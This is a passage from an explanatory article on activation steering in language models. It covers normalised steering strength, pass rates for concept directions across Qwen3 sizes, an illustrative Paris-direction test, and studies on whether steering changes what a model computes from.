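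To make strengths comparable, Wu and colleagues scale the vector to a fixed fraction $c$ of the residual stream's length:

$$h' = h + c\,\lVert h \rVert\, \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

For example, a vector of length 10 is 20% of a stream of length 50 but only 5% of a stream of length 200. With $c = 0.2$, the vectors would have lengths of 10 and 40. In the Qwen3 models, the unscaled vectors ranged from 12% to 27% of the stream's length, with no clear relationship to model size.

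The team tested 24 concepts, including cities, people, objects, animals and abstract ideas. They chose the layer and strength using three-quarters of the concepts, scored the rest, and repeated this with different splits until they had scored all 24. A concept passed if the target, control and random directions all behaved as required. The last column comes from an earlier test that used fewer concepts and a hand-picked layer and strength, so the two pass rates aren't directly comparable.

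| Qwen3 model | Concepts that passed, held-out settings | Pass rate, fixed settings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 17 of 24 (71%) | 50% |
| 1.7B | 24 of 24 (100%) | 88% |
| 4B | 19 of 24 (79%) | 25% |
| 8B | 19 of 24 (79%) | 50% |
| 14B | 18 of 24 (75%) | 25% |

Most of the concepts passed in every model. Held-out selection always chose a layer about 80% of the way through the network, whereas the fixed layer was two-thirds of the way through. A researcher who used only the fixed settings might have concluded that the larger models were harder to steer.

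With normalised strength and held-out settings, the effect on the log-probabilities rose by an estimated 0.31 for each doubling of model size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73). The trend is no longer clear, but a moderate increase remains possible.

It is less certain that normalisation removed the original trend. Wu and colleagues tested unscaled and normalised strength, each with fixed and held-out settings, and always measured the target against a control. None of the four combinations gave a significant trend, not even unscaled strength at fixed settings, so changing the measure was enough to remove it. A better reason to normalise is that unscaled vectors aren't comparable. Normalising doesn't completely solve this, because two models can differ in how sensitive they are to a vector that makes up the same fraction of the stream.

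In the audit, adding a direction produced the concept, but fixing the activation of a single MLP neuron that responded selectively to the concept didn't, and it made the output worse. The neurons' selectivity also fell by more than half on held-out text in one representative model.

### Checking the Paris direction

Wu and colleagues' Paris direction illustrates these requirements. They averaged the stream over a few sentences in English and Chinese, some naming Paris and others only describing it, and subtracted the average over ten neutral sentences. They added the direction to prompts such as "My favourite … is" and compared the probabilities of "Paris", "France", "Eiffel" and "French" with those of words for Tokyo.

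Suppose we choose the layer and steering strength using other concepts, give all the vectors the same length, and get the following invented results.

| Vector added | Change in log-probability of Paris words minus Tokyo words |
|---|---|
| Paris direction | +3.0 |
| Tokyo direction | −2.5 |
| Five random directions | −0.4 to +0.5 |

The Paris direction would pass with these results if the null and the confidence intervals supported them. If random directions also gave about +3, the effect would come from disturbing the model in general. If the Tokyo direction gave +2.5 instead of −2.5, both directions might represent cities or travel, with the Paris words being easier to promote.

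A direction for France would also pass the test with Tokyo as the control, because two of the four target words are "France" and "French". Using Lyon as the control and removing those two words would test more strictly whether the direction is about Paris.

Wu and colleagues calculate their confidence intervals by resampling concepts, so the intervals describe the average effect over all 24 concepts. An interval for Paris alone would require varying the prompts, and the main analysis used only six prompts.

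Generated text helps show what passing means. Asked for a short everyday story, Llama 3.1 8B wrote about a woman looking out at her garden. With the Paris direction at $c = 0.2$, she looked out at a Parisian street and the Eiffel Tower. At $c = 0.35$, the model just repeated "Parisian", "Paris" and "France". The Dolphin direction at $c = 0.2$ moved the story to the sea, so not every concept vector moves it to Paris.

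Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't test directions built without the concept's name, or measure the effect without counting related words. Most descriptions of Paris mention things associated with it, and the best layer is late in the network, so the direction may do little more than make related words more likely.

### From steering to the model's own computation

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, call a successful steering vector a "control handle". Its success shows that changing the activations in this way changes the output under the tested conditions. The claim that the model *represents* the intended concept is stronger, because the vector could mix several concepts or work through a shortcut. In a pilot review of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read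 as stronger than the evidence supported.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) give an example of stronger evidence in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. They then altered the model's internal representation of one written state without changing the text. If the model uses this representation as the current state, the next state it writes should be the result of applying the next move to the altered state.

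This happened in 80% of held-out cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits. Changing the next move changed the answer to match, so the edit had given the model a state to work from, not just a particular answer.

Function vectors, the task vectors that Ernst and colleagues compared with DSI, gave different results. Shih and colleagues started from prompts with scrambled worked examples, such as "dog" paired with the Spanish word for cat. As a reference, they replaced the last token's stream vectors from one layer onward with those from a prompt whose examples were correctly paired. The table shows how much of this replacement's effect each simpler intervention achieved.

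| Intervention at one layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the vector from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector, scaled to the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Function vector at full strength | 54% | 82% |

At full strength, the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference in activation between the scrambled and correct prompts, so they don't work by recreating the model's normal activation. But the team tested only one task and one layer per model, and changed only the last token. The model may represent the task at earlier tokens or assemble it in later layers.

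In Llama, no control vector of the same length performed nearly as well as the function vector. In Qwen, three control vectors taken from real activations or another task achieved 61% to 67%, slightly more than the function vector, while a random vector achieved 18%. If the random vector had been the only control, Qwen's function vector would have looked specific to the task.

Steering in a straight line can also take a model's activations outside their usual range when they follow a curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) compares steering along a straight line with steering along the curve in a task where activations track the mean of a distribution. Straight-line steering produced predictions far from the intended distributions, while steering along the curve kept them much closer.

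Researchers could adapt the experiment with moves and states to test the Paris direction. They could give the model a passage about a traveller in Tokyo, replace the Tokyo component of the stream with the Paris component at its natural size, and ask which currency the traveller needs. If the answer changed from yen to euros, and the model also named the Seine when asked about the city's river, later layers would probably be using the edited value as a location. A vector that only promotes words related to Paris would be more likely to produce "Paris" or "French" whatever the question.

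Even this wouldn't show that the unedited model relies on the direction. To test that, researchers could delete the direction from the unsteered model and check whether this harms its answers about Paris more than its answers about Tokyo. More harm to the Paris answers would mean that the model normally depends on something along that direction. If there were no such difference, the model might still hold the same information elsewhere.
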